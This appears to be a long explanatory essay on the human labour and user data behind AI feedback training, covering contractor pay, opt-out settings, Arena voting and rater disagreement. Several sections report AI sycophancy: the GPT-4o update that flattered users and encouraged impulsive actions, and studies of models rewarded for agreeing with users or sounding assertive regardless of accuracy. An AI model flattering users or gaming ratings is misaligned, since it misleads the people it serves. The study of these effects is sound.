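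People still grade some of the models' answers. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, describe lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates doing this work, while others demonstrate how they approach a problem. Mercor has also bought Deeptune, which spent two years building copies of hundreds of workplace applications where AI agents can practice. Foody argues that there is much left to teach because the United States has more than 800 occupations and every company has its own way of working. Mercor would profit if he is right, but his argument is a plausible reason to expect demand to last beyond the most obvious professions.

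*AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) contrasts this work with the rote online labeling jobs of the past. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) described the same market, whose recruits included bankers and engineers. But vendors still need less specialized work. On her second project for Mercor, Katya rated conversations between a chatbot and users who mostly seemed to be practicing English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She judged whether the chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone, much as InstructGPT's labelers had.

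### A project from start to finish

To work for Mercor, Katya first had to interview on camera with Melvin, an AI with a man's voice and no face. She thought the request looked like a scam and closed the page, but she came back several weeks later, still out of work. Melvin's questions about her résumé were specific, and she found the conversation strange but fairly pleasant.

Mercor made her an offer a few weeks later. To accept, she had to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software on her computer, all without pay. Other applicants take tests, and *AI Training Coding Jobs*, a guide for programmers from the job board AITraining.jobs, includes advice on passing vendors' coding assessments. Training can also be unpaid, according to the Communications Workers of America study.

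Katya then joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were already working. They invented questions that someone might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the results.

Project guidelines can't anticipate everything. One of Sama's labelers had to classify a story in which a character first resists sex and later seems to take part willingly. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence, but the documents TIME saw contain no reply. In the American survey, 87 percent of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those who had an estimated time for each task thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. If they were right, developers were paying for less reliable data and putting workers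 under pressure.

Two days after Katya started, the project stopped, and several days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on an apartment. Mercor offered her the chatbot-rating project at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory call. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep, because she was afraid that this job would disappear too.

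The television writer had a similar experience. One project was supposed to provide 20 hours of work a week for two months, but it ended after two weeks of 10 hours each, about an eighth of the expected total. In a passage quoted by Longreads (2026), the writer describes losing access to the task interface, the Slack channel and the documents overnight, with "No warning. No explanation."

Individual workers can also lose access. Dzieza, quoted in Longreads, says people with the right expertise can make decent money if they are fast and lucky and satisfy each platform's "mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". On Mechanical Turk, workers could at least see the approval rate that disqualified them from tasks.

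### Pay by country and profession

The highest rates come from advertisements. Recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). For law, medicine and finance jobs open to people in the United States, the median advertised rate on December 4, 2026, was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*.

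| Work | Hourly pay | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling harmful text in Kenya | $1.32 to $2 after tax | 2021–22 | Perrigo |
| US contractors' work on ChatGPT | $15 | 2023 | Williams and Miceli |
| Data work in the United States | Median $15 | About 2025 | Communications Workers of America |
| Programming and code review | $35 to $140 advertised, median $60 | December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
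| Law, medicine and finance | $24 to $300 advertised, depending on the vendor | December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| Civil rights law | $400 advertised | October 2026 | PYMNTS |

OpenAI was the customer for both the Kenyan labelers and the American contractors on ChatGPT, and the Americans earned roughly 7 to 11 times as much. The comparison is approximate because the Kenyan figures are after tax and the tasks differed, with the Kenyans doing the more distressing work.

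Williams and Miceli think pay should depend on the nature of the work and the value it creates. They reject the argument, often made by people who commission this work, that $2 an hour is fair in a low-wage country and that paying more would disrupt the local economy. Equal dollar pay would not mean equal living standards, because prices differ between countries, but Sama's junior labelers earned little even by local standards. They took home about $1.40 an hour, while the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52, presumably before tax. Doubling their take-home pay would have added about $1.40, before any extra tax, to the $12.50 that each hour of work cost OpenAI.

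A worker named Paul made a similar complaint to the Washington Post about the overseas workforce behind AI. Columbia Journalism Review quoted him as saying that he knew the budget was big, but "None of that is trickling down to us."

Pay differs even more between professions within one country. The $400 rate for attorneys is nearly 27 times the American data workers' median of $15. But advertised rates don't show what people earn overall, and an attorney who gets $400 an hour for one afternoon may earn less over a month than a rater with steady work. The job board also gets commissions on some of its links, which gives it a reason to make the market look busy. One of its programming jobs, at $50 an hour, had been open for nine months, and 54 of its 350 programming listings gave no hourly rate.

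Unpaid waiting reduces earnings further. Two thirds of the American workers surveyed spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. The median respondent worked 29 paid hours a week, so at the median wage:

- 29 paid hours × $15 = $435 a week
- with 3 unpaid hours: $435 ÷ 32 ≈ $13.59 an hour
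- with 8 unpaid hours: $435 ÷ 37 ≈ $11.76 an hour

Over a full year, $435 a week comes to $22,620. A quarter of the respondents relied on public assistance, mostly for food or medical care, and 86 percent worried about meeting their financial responsibilities.

### What workers know and what they can refuse

These workers know that they are training AI, unlike many people who solved reCAPTCHAs, but they often don't know whose AI it is. Nobody told Katya the client's name or what the project was for. But Sara Kubik, an attorney who also works for Mercor, knew that one of her projects was for OpenAI, according to The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026).

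Developers have a commercial reason for secrecy, since a rival who saw the tasks might work out what a new model was meant to do. But workers can't turn down a customer they object to if they don't know who it is. Kauffman, who worked on Mechanical Turk, has warned that data workers may have done work for the US military without knowing it. Mercor hopes to win business from Chinese AI developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Its American contractors might differ on whether to accept such work, but they can't decide for themselves if the project only refers to "the client".

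Not knowing what the data is for matters more when it is personal. Williams and Miceli describe tasks that ask workers to record their voices or upload photographs of themselves, their families and their homes. The workers don't learn what kind of system will use the pictures, and the relatives in them may not have agreed to this.

Contracts can also cover work someone did before taking the job. Mercor says its terms apply to a person's existing writing or code only if they choose to use it on a project. A lawyer who pastes in a document she wrote years ago could therefore bring it under the contract. Some jobs also require monitoring software, and Moneywise reports that Mercor contractors have complained of intrusive surveillance and of being "treated like cattle".

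Secrecy agreements also make it harder for outsiders to learn about this work. The American study found the agreements so restrictive that workers feared breaking them by acting together to improve conditions. OpenAI did not disclose which outsourcing companies it used, and TIME's four sources spoke anonymously to protect their livelihoods.

The Kenyan project shows how hard it can be to refuse disturbing material even when the rules allow it. OpenAI believed that Sama's workers could opt out without penalty. But a junior labeler earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a $70 bonus for explicit content. If opting out meant moving to ordinary work, as it did for most of the team after the cancellation, a labeler would have lost 29 percent of that income. Anthropic's workers in 2022 could switch between writing harmful and helpful conversations, which was a more practical way to refuse,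 provided both tasks paid about the same. Support afterwards is also uncertain, since only 23 percent of the American workers surveyed had health insurance from their employer.

The better professionals do this work, the more useful the model may become as a substitute for them. In the American survey, 52 percent believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 percent thought it would replace their own. These figures reflect only workers' expectations. Some people doing this work had already lost jobs. Futurism describes one, Peter Valdes-Dapena, an automotive journalist who was laid off in 2024 and now critiques news articles written by AI. Katie Williams, a video editor who had spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor, said, "I joked with my friends I'm training AI to take my job someday."

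Knowing this gives an individual very little control. If one video editor refuses, Mercor can ask another, so the editor who refuses loses the money and probably faces the same competition from AI later. It is therefore reasonable for each person to accept the work, even if the profession would be better off if everyone refused.

### Why people take the work

Kubik thinks the threat is exaggerated, at least for lawyers, although she is less sure about some legal assistants. She runs her own practice and trains AI when business is slow. She finds the work rewarding, has done it for two other companies, and says most people who ask her about Mercor want to work there too. Katya also enjoyed writing questions and answers, and thought the pay was good. She told Dzieza it felt like having a real job.

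Others had few alternatives. A woman with an Ivy League doctorate, who used the pseudonym Jen, was living with her sister and relying on food stamps when she applied for a $55-an-hour job through Mercor. The job paid far more than she had earned as a cashier and substitute teacher, according to Futurism.

Many people also need to work from home or at unusual hours. Kauffman recalls that companies marketed this kind of work to single parents, caregivers and people with disabilities who couldn't easily take ordinary jobs. The workers in the American study valued its flexibility, though many were unhappy with the pay.

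Mercor says its contractors "choose when and how much to work". They can turn down hours, but they can't get more when a project stops. Kubik has clients of her own, so a canceled project means she has less work that month. Katya needed this kind of work to rent an apartment, so when a project was canceled, she accepted the next offer on a Sunday night with 45 minutes' notice.

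## What do users of AI products contribute without being paid?

The people whose chatbot conversations Katya rated for Mercor also contributed, since they wrote half of the material she judged. In return they presumably got only some practice in English. Chatbot users supply huge numbers of these conversations, and some also rate answers or vote for one model over another. Pokémon Go players have filmed their surroundings for a mapping model.

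### Conversations with chatbots

Users can judge an AI's answers in conversation without being asked to. A user who replies "no, I meant the other file" is marking the previous answer as wrong. Companies can also have other people judge the answers to users' questions. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), human reviewers read some chats, assess whether the answers were inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones for Google's models to learn from.

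OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all let people with consumer accounts refuse to have their chats used for training. In late 2026 the settings differed in where they started and in what refusing cost:

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | On | On for adults | Users choose, but the 2025 pop-up had the switch preset to on |
| Cost of refusing | Chat history stays | No saved activity, and some features stop working | Chat storage falls from five years to 30 days |
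| What the company may still use | Rated conversations and some cybersecurity sessions | Rated chats and anonymized data | Rated conversations and chats flagged for safety |

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* calls the training setting "Improve the model for everyone". The name describes the benefit, and users have to read further to learn that the setting is about training. The default is the same for free users and for people who pay for Plus or Pro, so paying does not in itself exempt someone from contributing. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that business customers' data is not used for training unless they opt in, and Anthropic's new policy also excludes its commercial customers. Businesses probably get the more protective default because they have trade secrets and lawyers.

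Opting out of training has more drawbacks with Google's Gemini. A single setting, Keep activity, controls both whether Gemini saves a user's chats and whether Google trains on them. Google (2025) stated that the setting, under an earlier name, was on by default for adults, and Martisiute (2026), in *Google AI Privacy Settings Guide*, found the same in July 2026. Turning it off also disconnects Gemini from Google Workspace and disables the feature that carries out tasks in a remote browser. Once a reviewer has seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes it.

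European data protection law requires a company to name a legal basis for each use of personal data. In its notice for Europe, Google cites its "legitimate interests" as the basis for using ordinary chats to improve its models, and says users can opt out. For voice recordings and live video, it relies on consent and uses them for improvement only if the user opts in.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

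Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if users had opted in. On August 28, 2025, it announced that it would ask all consumer users whether it could train on their chats. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) described the change as "giving users the choice", while Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out.

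Both descriptions are fair. Existing users saw a pop-up and had to make a choice by October 8 to keep using Claude. But ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* reported that the pop-up had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller training switch already set to "On". Anyone who clicked "Accept" without changing the switch agreed to training and to five years of storage.

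The change covered only new chats and old ones that users resumed. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that if users later opt out, the company will leave their stored chats out of future training runs, but the data will stay in runs that have already started and in finished models.

As with reCAPTCHA, people come to these products for something else and contribute while using them. Refusing is easier, because ChatGPT users can opt out of training and keep using ChatGPT, whereas the court in the reCAPTCHA case treated giving up Gmail as the only alternative. The companies also disclose the use more clearly, in their settings and help pages. However, when training is on by default, users who do nothing are counted as agreeing, and publishing an explanation doesn't show that users have read it. Anthropic's pop-up was better evidence of consent than a help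 page, and would have been stronger evidence if the switch had been off by default or had no default.

### Thumbs up, thumbs down

Clicking a thumb under an answer looks like a more deliberate contribution, because the user knows that they are giving an opinion and can choose not to. But they may not expect that rating one answer can also hand over a whole conversation or more, including material they had chosen to withhold. At OpenAI, one click can make the entire conversation available for training, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to its page *Is my data used for model training?* At Google, feedback from someone who has turned Keep activity off can include the last 24 hours of their chats, along with uploaded files.

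These ratings helped make an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, *sycophantic*, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of being honest or useful. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

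OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, covering, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI has not published the weights, but an invented example shows how an extra signal can change what a model learns. Suppose a user asks about quitting a job to sell ice sculptures, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one:

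| | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total, with thumbs at 10% | Total, with thumbs at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

With these scores, a flattering answer gets the higher total once the thumbs signal counts for more than about 36 percent of it. This can happen even if nobody wants a flattering model and every user rates answers sincerely. Unlike InstructGPT's paid labelers, ChatGPT users have no written guidelines and often can't check an answer, since they may have asked because they didn't know it.

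OpenAI blamed the ratings only in part. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. It believed that they had weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. In its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". This is good evidence that OpenAI considered the ratings part of the cause, but not of how large a part they played, which controlled studies are better suited to measure.

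Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Before launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' response. Because the model had been trained partly to earn thumbs-up and the test partly counted thumbs-up, the test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

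By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, block launches over behavior problems even when user tests look good, and let volunteers try some models before release, but it did not promise to stop using the ratings. In a comment collected in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, said he thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

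The ESP Game and reCAPTCHA each had some defense against careless answers, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating has none. There is no known right answer to "did you like this?" to check the rating against, and even an honest rating can be bad training data.

### Voting in Arena

Arena asks volunteers to compare AI models. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and used to be called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types any request, and two unnamed models answer it. The visitor votes for the better answer or calls a tie, and only then sees the models' names. Votes cast after the names appear don't count toward the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena uses the other votes to calculate a score for each model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models also use. Beating a strong model therefore raises a score more than beating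 a weak one.

Some of the models have codenames because their developers have not released them yet. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on such a model, gives the developer the results privately and shares conversations to help improve it, so users can affect a product they never hear about again.

In September 2025, LMArena began selling detailed evaluations based on its community's feedback. At the time, it reported more than 3 million monthly users and 2 million monthly votes. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported that its annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. In October, investors valued it at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The research firm Sacra notes in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* that developers pay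 according to the number of votes and prompts they use, while the evaluators "work for free".

At 2 million votes a month, $100 million in annual revenue is about $4 a vote. The figure is probably lower if voting has grown, and it counts revenue, not profit. Still, Snow and colleagues had paid Mechanical Turk workers about an eighth of a cent per label.

Volunteers aren't allowed to earn a share of this by selling their votes, because Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) forbids "paying or accepting any compensation in exchange for votes". The ban is part of a clause against manipulating the rankings, and it is sensible because a developer could otherwise buy first place. The same terms give the company a perpetual, irrevocable license to earn money from what users write. In return, voters can use leading models for free and sometimes try one before its release.

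Arena's disclosure is better than the ESP Game's. Arena openly asks people to judge AI models, and it states in its FAQ that it sells evaluations and shares conversations with developers. Refusing to contribute is harder for people who only want to chat, because Arena collects prompts for research even in the mode without voting, though they can use another chatbot.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

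*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that a few large companies benefited far more than others from the volunteers' work. The paper discloses that many of its contributors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. It examined 2 million votes on 243 models and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4. Developers did not have to publish the scores of the versions they dropped.

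Choosing the best of several scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score includes some luck. For N versions with estimated scores β̂₁ to β̂_N, the paper writes this as

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ]

If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of about 10 points, the highest score among 27 identical models will be about 20 points too high on average. To test this effect, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. They entered only two copies to limit their use of the volunteers' time.

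Arena replied that these two scores were within each other's margins of error, so the experiment had found ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher score benefits from noise. Arena's better argument is that the advantage shrinks as new votes arrive after a model's release, since they don't favor the model just because earlier votes did. Arena calculates that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and less as more come in.

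The paper's estimates of the effect are shaky. It gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that such figures came from a simulation in which the researchers chose how much the versions varied.

Arena also said that any developer could test as many versions as it had the capacity for, and that finding the best one was "a good thing". That is true only if the version Arena's voters prefer is also the better model. There is reason to doubt this, because OpenAI's users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o in its trial.

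The second complaint was about who receives the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of it and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7 percent. Companies that test more versions receive more data. Cohere's share of the prompts it could collect rose from 5.9 percent with one version to 19.4 percent with three. Arena objected that an earlier figure of 8.8 percent for open models left out well-known ones such as Llama, and said the correct share was 40.9 percent. The revised paper's figures for all open models add up to 38.6 percent, close to Arena's figure.

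Singh and colleagues disagree with Arena about what Arena's data is worth. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Arena pointed out that an AI model, not a person, judged that test. The experiment therefore shows that the data helps on Arena-style questions, but not how much it would help with Arena's voters.

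Arena now publishes a list of retired models. If it tested a model before release, it marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. It still gives developers the results of unreleased models privately, so volunteers can't see all the results their votes produced, though they can learn from the policy that they may be testing products.

### Scans from Pokémon Go

Pokémon Go, a phone game that Niantic launched in 2016, sends players to real landmarks. From 2020, players could also film some of these places from several angles in exchange for in-game items. In November 2024, Niantic announced that it was using such scans to build a "large geospatial model", which would learn what places look like in three dimensions. The model might be able to locate someone standing behind a church that players had filmed only from the front, because it would have learned from other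 churches what the back of one tends to look like. Niantic had scans of about 10 million locations and was receiving roughly a million new scans a week from its games and a separate scanning app.

Headlines suggested that everyone who had played Pokémon Go had trained an AI. Niantic replied that walking around and playing did not train the model, and that scanning was optional. This matters for consent because a player had to stop and film something, such as a statue, to contribute a scan. Players could skip scanning and still catch Pokémon, but they could not play the ESP Game without producing labels. Otherwise, the exchange was much like Peekaboom's, in which players received game rewards for producing data useful for computer vision.

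Players knew they were making scans, and Niantic had told them the scans would help it build 3D maps for augmented reality, which overlays digital objects on a camera's view. But in 2020 they could not have known about a model announced four years later, with possible uses in robotics. reCAPTCHA's users were in a similar position when it replaced words from old books with house numbers. In 2025 Niantic sold Pokémon Go and its other main games to Scopely for $3.5 billion and moved its mapping business into a new company, Niantic Spatial. Players who had scanned local landmarks for a few in-game items had helped build a product for a company that no longer ran the game.

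## Which assumptions about human feedback come from this history, and do they hold?

When developers train a model on people's ratings, they take several things for granted about the ratings and the people who gave them. Five of these assumptions had already worked reasonably well in an earlier system:

| Assumption | Where it seemed reasonable | Other origins |
|---|---|---|
| An answer that people agree on is right | ESP Game, reCAPTCHA, ImageNet | Psychologists' measures of agreement |
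| It doesn't matter which people answer | Mechanical Turk, which identified workers by number | The cost of asking more people |
| A quick choice shows what is good for someone | Matchin, comparisons of short video clips | Economists' methods of inferring what people want |
| The rater is a person working without help | reCAPTCHA, which used words software couldn't read | A lack of software that could do the work |
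| Pay and conditions don't affect the answers | The ESP Game's unpaid players, Mechanical Turk's very cheap labels | Tight budgets |

Several of these ideas are older than the systems that made them look safe. The psychologist Jacob Cohen published a widely used measure of agreement in 1960:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often two people agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 73 percent of the time. If chance agreement was 50 percent, κ was 0.46, meaning they achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over chance. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on feedback for text-generating models, lists Cohen's κ among the standard ways to assess raters. It also describes work that models people as "noisily-rational", meaning they usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes.

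Economists use "revealed preference" for the assumptions that let them infer what people want from what they choose. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) avoided the term for ratings of chatbot answers in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, because a rating doesn't by itself justify those assumptions.

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, wrote that labeling took so much time and money that it was standard practice to collect only one person's label for most examples, often more than 90 percent of them. Crowd platforms made it cheaper to ask several people about each example, but developers using RLHF mostly went back to asking one.

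These assumptions come only partly from this history. RLHF developers recruited workers through crowd platforms and adopted practices used there, such as scoring people by their agreement with others. But the statistical methods were older than the platforms, and developers with limited budgets would probably have made some of the same assumptions anyway.

### Does agreement show that an answer is right?

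Aroyo and Welty asked crowd workers how two medical terms in a sentence were related. When a sentence described antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus, everyone chose "treats". Another sentence described how people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were scarce during World War II. For that one, some workers chose "treats" and others chose "prevents". They weren't necessarily careless, because the sentence is unclear about what antibiotics do to typhus.

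A majority vote would hide this difference between the sentences. Aroyo and Welty instead gave every possible relation a score, which was its number of votes divided by the square root of the sum of all the squared vote counts. Suppose eight workers choose "cause" and six choose "side effect":

- cause: 8 / √(8² + 6²) = 0.8
- side effect: 6 / √(8² + 6²) = 0.6

If all 14 had chosen "cause", the sentence would have scored 1. A program trained on these scores can learn more from clear sentences than from vague ones. In Aroyo and Welty's experiments, the pattern of answers settled at about 15 workers per sentence, although they expected this number to vary with the subject.

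Aroyo and Welty also questioned two usual remedies for disagreement, writing more detailed guidelines and hiring experts. Guidelines from 2002 told labelers to treat geographic relations as fixed, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the capital counted as placing her in the capital. Labelers who follow such a rule will agree more often but won't be more accurate. By Aroyo and Welty's measure, medical experts were right 79 percent of the time and the crowd 81 percent. Experts sometimes marked a relation because they knew it was medically true, even though the sentence did not state it.

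Aroyo and Welty's experiments don't support their broad claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". The total on an Expensify receipt does not depend on who reads it, and someone who types a different number has made a mistake. Disagreement is more informative when the question leaves room for interpretation, as many questions about chatbot answers do.

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and concluded that researchers still commonly treat disagreement as noise. More than half of the papers came from two conferences on how people use computers, so the review is better evidence about academic research than about AI companies.

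Munir and colleagues describe several ways to keep disagreement in the data. For example, a model can learn to predict each rater's answer separately, or raters can explain their choices so that researchers can tell a considered minority opinion from a careless click. Anthropic's researchers had already decided by 2022 not to judge workers by their agreement scores. But none of this helps much when only one person has judged each pair, because then the data contains no disagreement.

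### How a 60/40 split disappears

Suppose 100 people compare two replies to someone who has been turned down for a job. Reply A is blunt and reply B is sympathetic. The same totals can come from two very different groups:

| | Divided group | Undecided group |
|---|---|---|
| How people choose | 60 always choose A, 40 always choose B | Each person chooses A 60 percent of the time |
| Share of choices for A | 60% | 60% |
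| Difference in reward, log(0.6 / 0.4) | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The Bradley-Terry formula can give a blunt reply the same advantage whether 40 of 100 people dislike blunt replies and the other 60 prefer them, or all 100 slightly prefer them. The reward model therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

Training then makes the difference larger. Under the rule that subtracts β × log(π_new / π_old) from the reward, the best possible strategy for the language model is to multiply the odds of writing A instead of B by

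exp(0.405 / β)

With the β of 0.05 that OpenAI's summarization researchers used, this is about 3,300. A model that initially wrote each reply half the time would end up writing A 99.97 percent of the time. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum, and real reward models are less exact. But even a partial move toward it turns a 60 percent majority into something closer to unanimity.

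If the model always writes A, nobody in the undecided group loses much, but 40 people in the divided group get a reply they would never have chosen. Always writing B would be worse, since it would leave 60 people unhappy. The developer could do better by training the model to ask what kind of reply someone wants. Keeping track of who chose what could also help, but each person would have to judge several similar pairs before a pattern became visible.

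### Does it matter who the raters are?

In an experiment from *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were, then answer questions about their own beliefs. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing.

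| What people rated | Characteristic of the rater | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| How racist the anti-Black posts were | Racist beliefs | −0.57 |
| How racist the anti-Black posts were | Belief that hate speech is harmful | 0.53 |
| How racist the anti-Black posts were | Conservative politics | −0.44 |
| How offensive the swearing was | Traditional values | 0.25 |
| How racist the posts in African American English were | Racist beliefs | 0.09 |

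A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean that the characteristic predicted the rating perfectly, and 0 that it did not help predict it. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two have in common. Raters' racist beliefs accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings of the anti-Black posts, but less than 1 percent for the posts in African American English. Who rated the posts therefore mattered much more for the anti-Black ones.

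Race made less difference than beliefs did. On average, Black workers rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white workers rated them 3.59. A developer who balanced a team by race could still have a team that leaned heavily toward one set of beliefs.

Sap and colleagues chose these posts to bring out differences and gave the workers no definition of "offensive." The researchers also had 173 people rate 571 posts from existing collections, as in an ordinary labeling project. People with more racist beliefs still gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but the relationship looked weaker. The researchers then examined Perspective API, a widely used program for detecting toxic comments. Its scores for anti-Black posts had a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs and 0.17 with those of people low in them. That difference narrowly missed the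 usual standard for statistical significance, and it applies only to the 2021 version of the program.

Raters also differ in which chatbots they like. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models about subjects of their choice. At the start of each conversation, participants saw replies from up to four models and rated each on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers encouraged participants to raise controversial subjects and things that mattered to them personally, where the researchers expected disagreement.

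In a sample of Americans chosen to resemble the population, even the most popular model came first only 45 percent of the time when compared with three randomly chosen others. Chance alone would give 25 percent, but people still usually preferred another model. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and another ranked seven places lower in Asia. Random groups of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so some of these shifts may be noise or reflect what people chose to discuss.

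Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everyone. On average, the models chosen by panels of 100 white Americans suited the whole American sample slightly better than those chosen by panels of 100 representative Americans, but they left non-white Americans worse off. So the average can improve while a minority loses, as in the 60/40 example.

All 21 models are now obsolete and their rankings are only of historical interest, but the ratings are still useful for studying how people differ. *PRISM-X* (2026) used them in experiments on fine-tuning models to individual users' preferences. Tailoring a model to each person avoids imposing one group's taste on another, but it would make the next assumption more important, because a model that learns what one person likes to hear could learn just to agree with them.

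Companies also choose raters more deliberately than a typical Mechanical Turk requester did. OpenAI asked applicants for InstructGPT labeling work which cultural groups they felt able to judge, and data vendors now recruit by profession. A developer can therefore have lawyers judge legal answers, but those lawyers may not hold a representative range of views on anything else.

### Does a quick choice show what is good for someone?

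People could judge a simulated robot's backflip in seconds because everything they needed was on the screen. A false statement in a chatbot's answer can look like a true one, so a quick judgment may miss it.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo asked one group of crowd workers to give each of 900 answers and summaries an overall score from 1 to 5. Another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, even though a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer.

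The researchers then told the models to sound cautious or assertive without telling the workers, and checked 300 of the resulting texts themselves. The table shows the percentage of texts in which each group reported a factual error:

| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

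The workers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they still missed most of the errors in assertive texts. The researchers' percentages are rough because they checked only about 60 texts of each kind and knew what they were looking for, but the difference between 2.2 and 24.6 percent is too large to be explained by these limitations. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, so training on such scores rewards a model for sounding more certain whether or not it is right.

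Another easy way to please a rater is to agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers using 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and then calculated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreeing with the user was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer people chose, and truthfulness also helped. Any one feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points.

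Six points is a small effect in a single comparison, but by the calculation in the 60/40 example, an ideal learner would turn a 56 to 44 preference into odds of more than 100 to 1. In practice, as Anthropic trained Claude 2, the model became more likely to praise work that a user liked and to repeat a user's mistakes, but some other forms of sycophancy did not increase. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so people's comparisons can't have been the only cause.

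Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people would choose a correction over agreement. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote two kinds of reply, one that explained the mistake and one that endorsed it persuasively. Five crowd workers judged each pair without internet access. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above the correction 45 percent of the time for the hardest misconceptions. When the correction gave no explanation, the model scored the falsehood higher 95 percent of the time across all the misconceptions.

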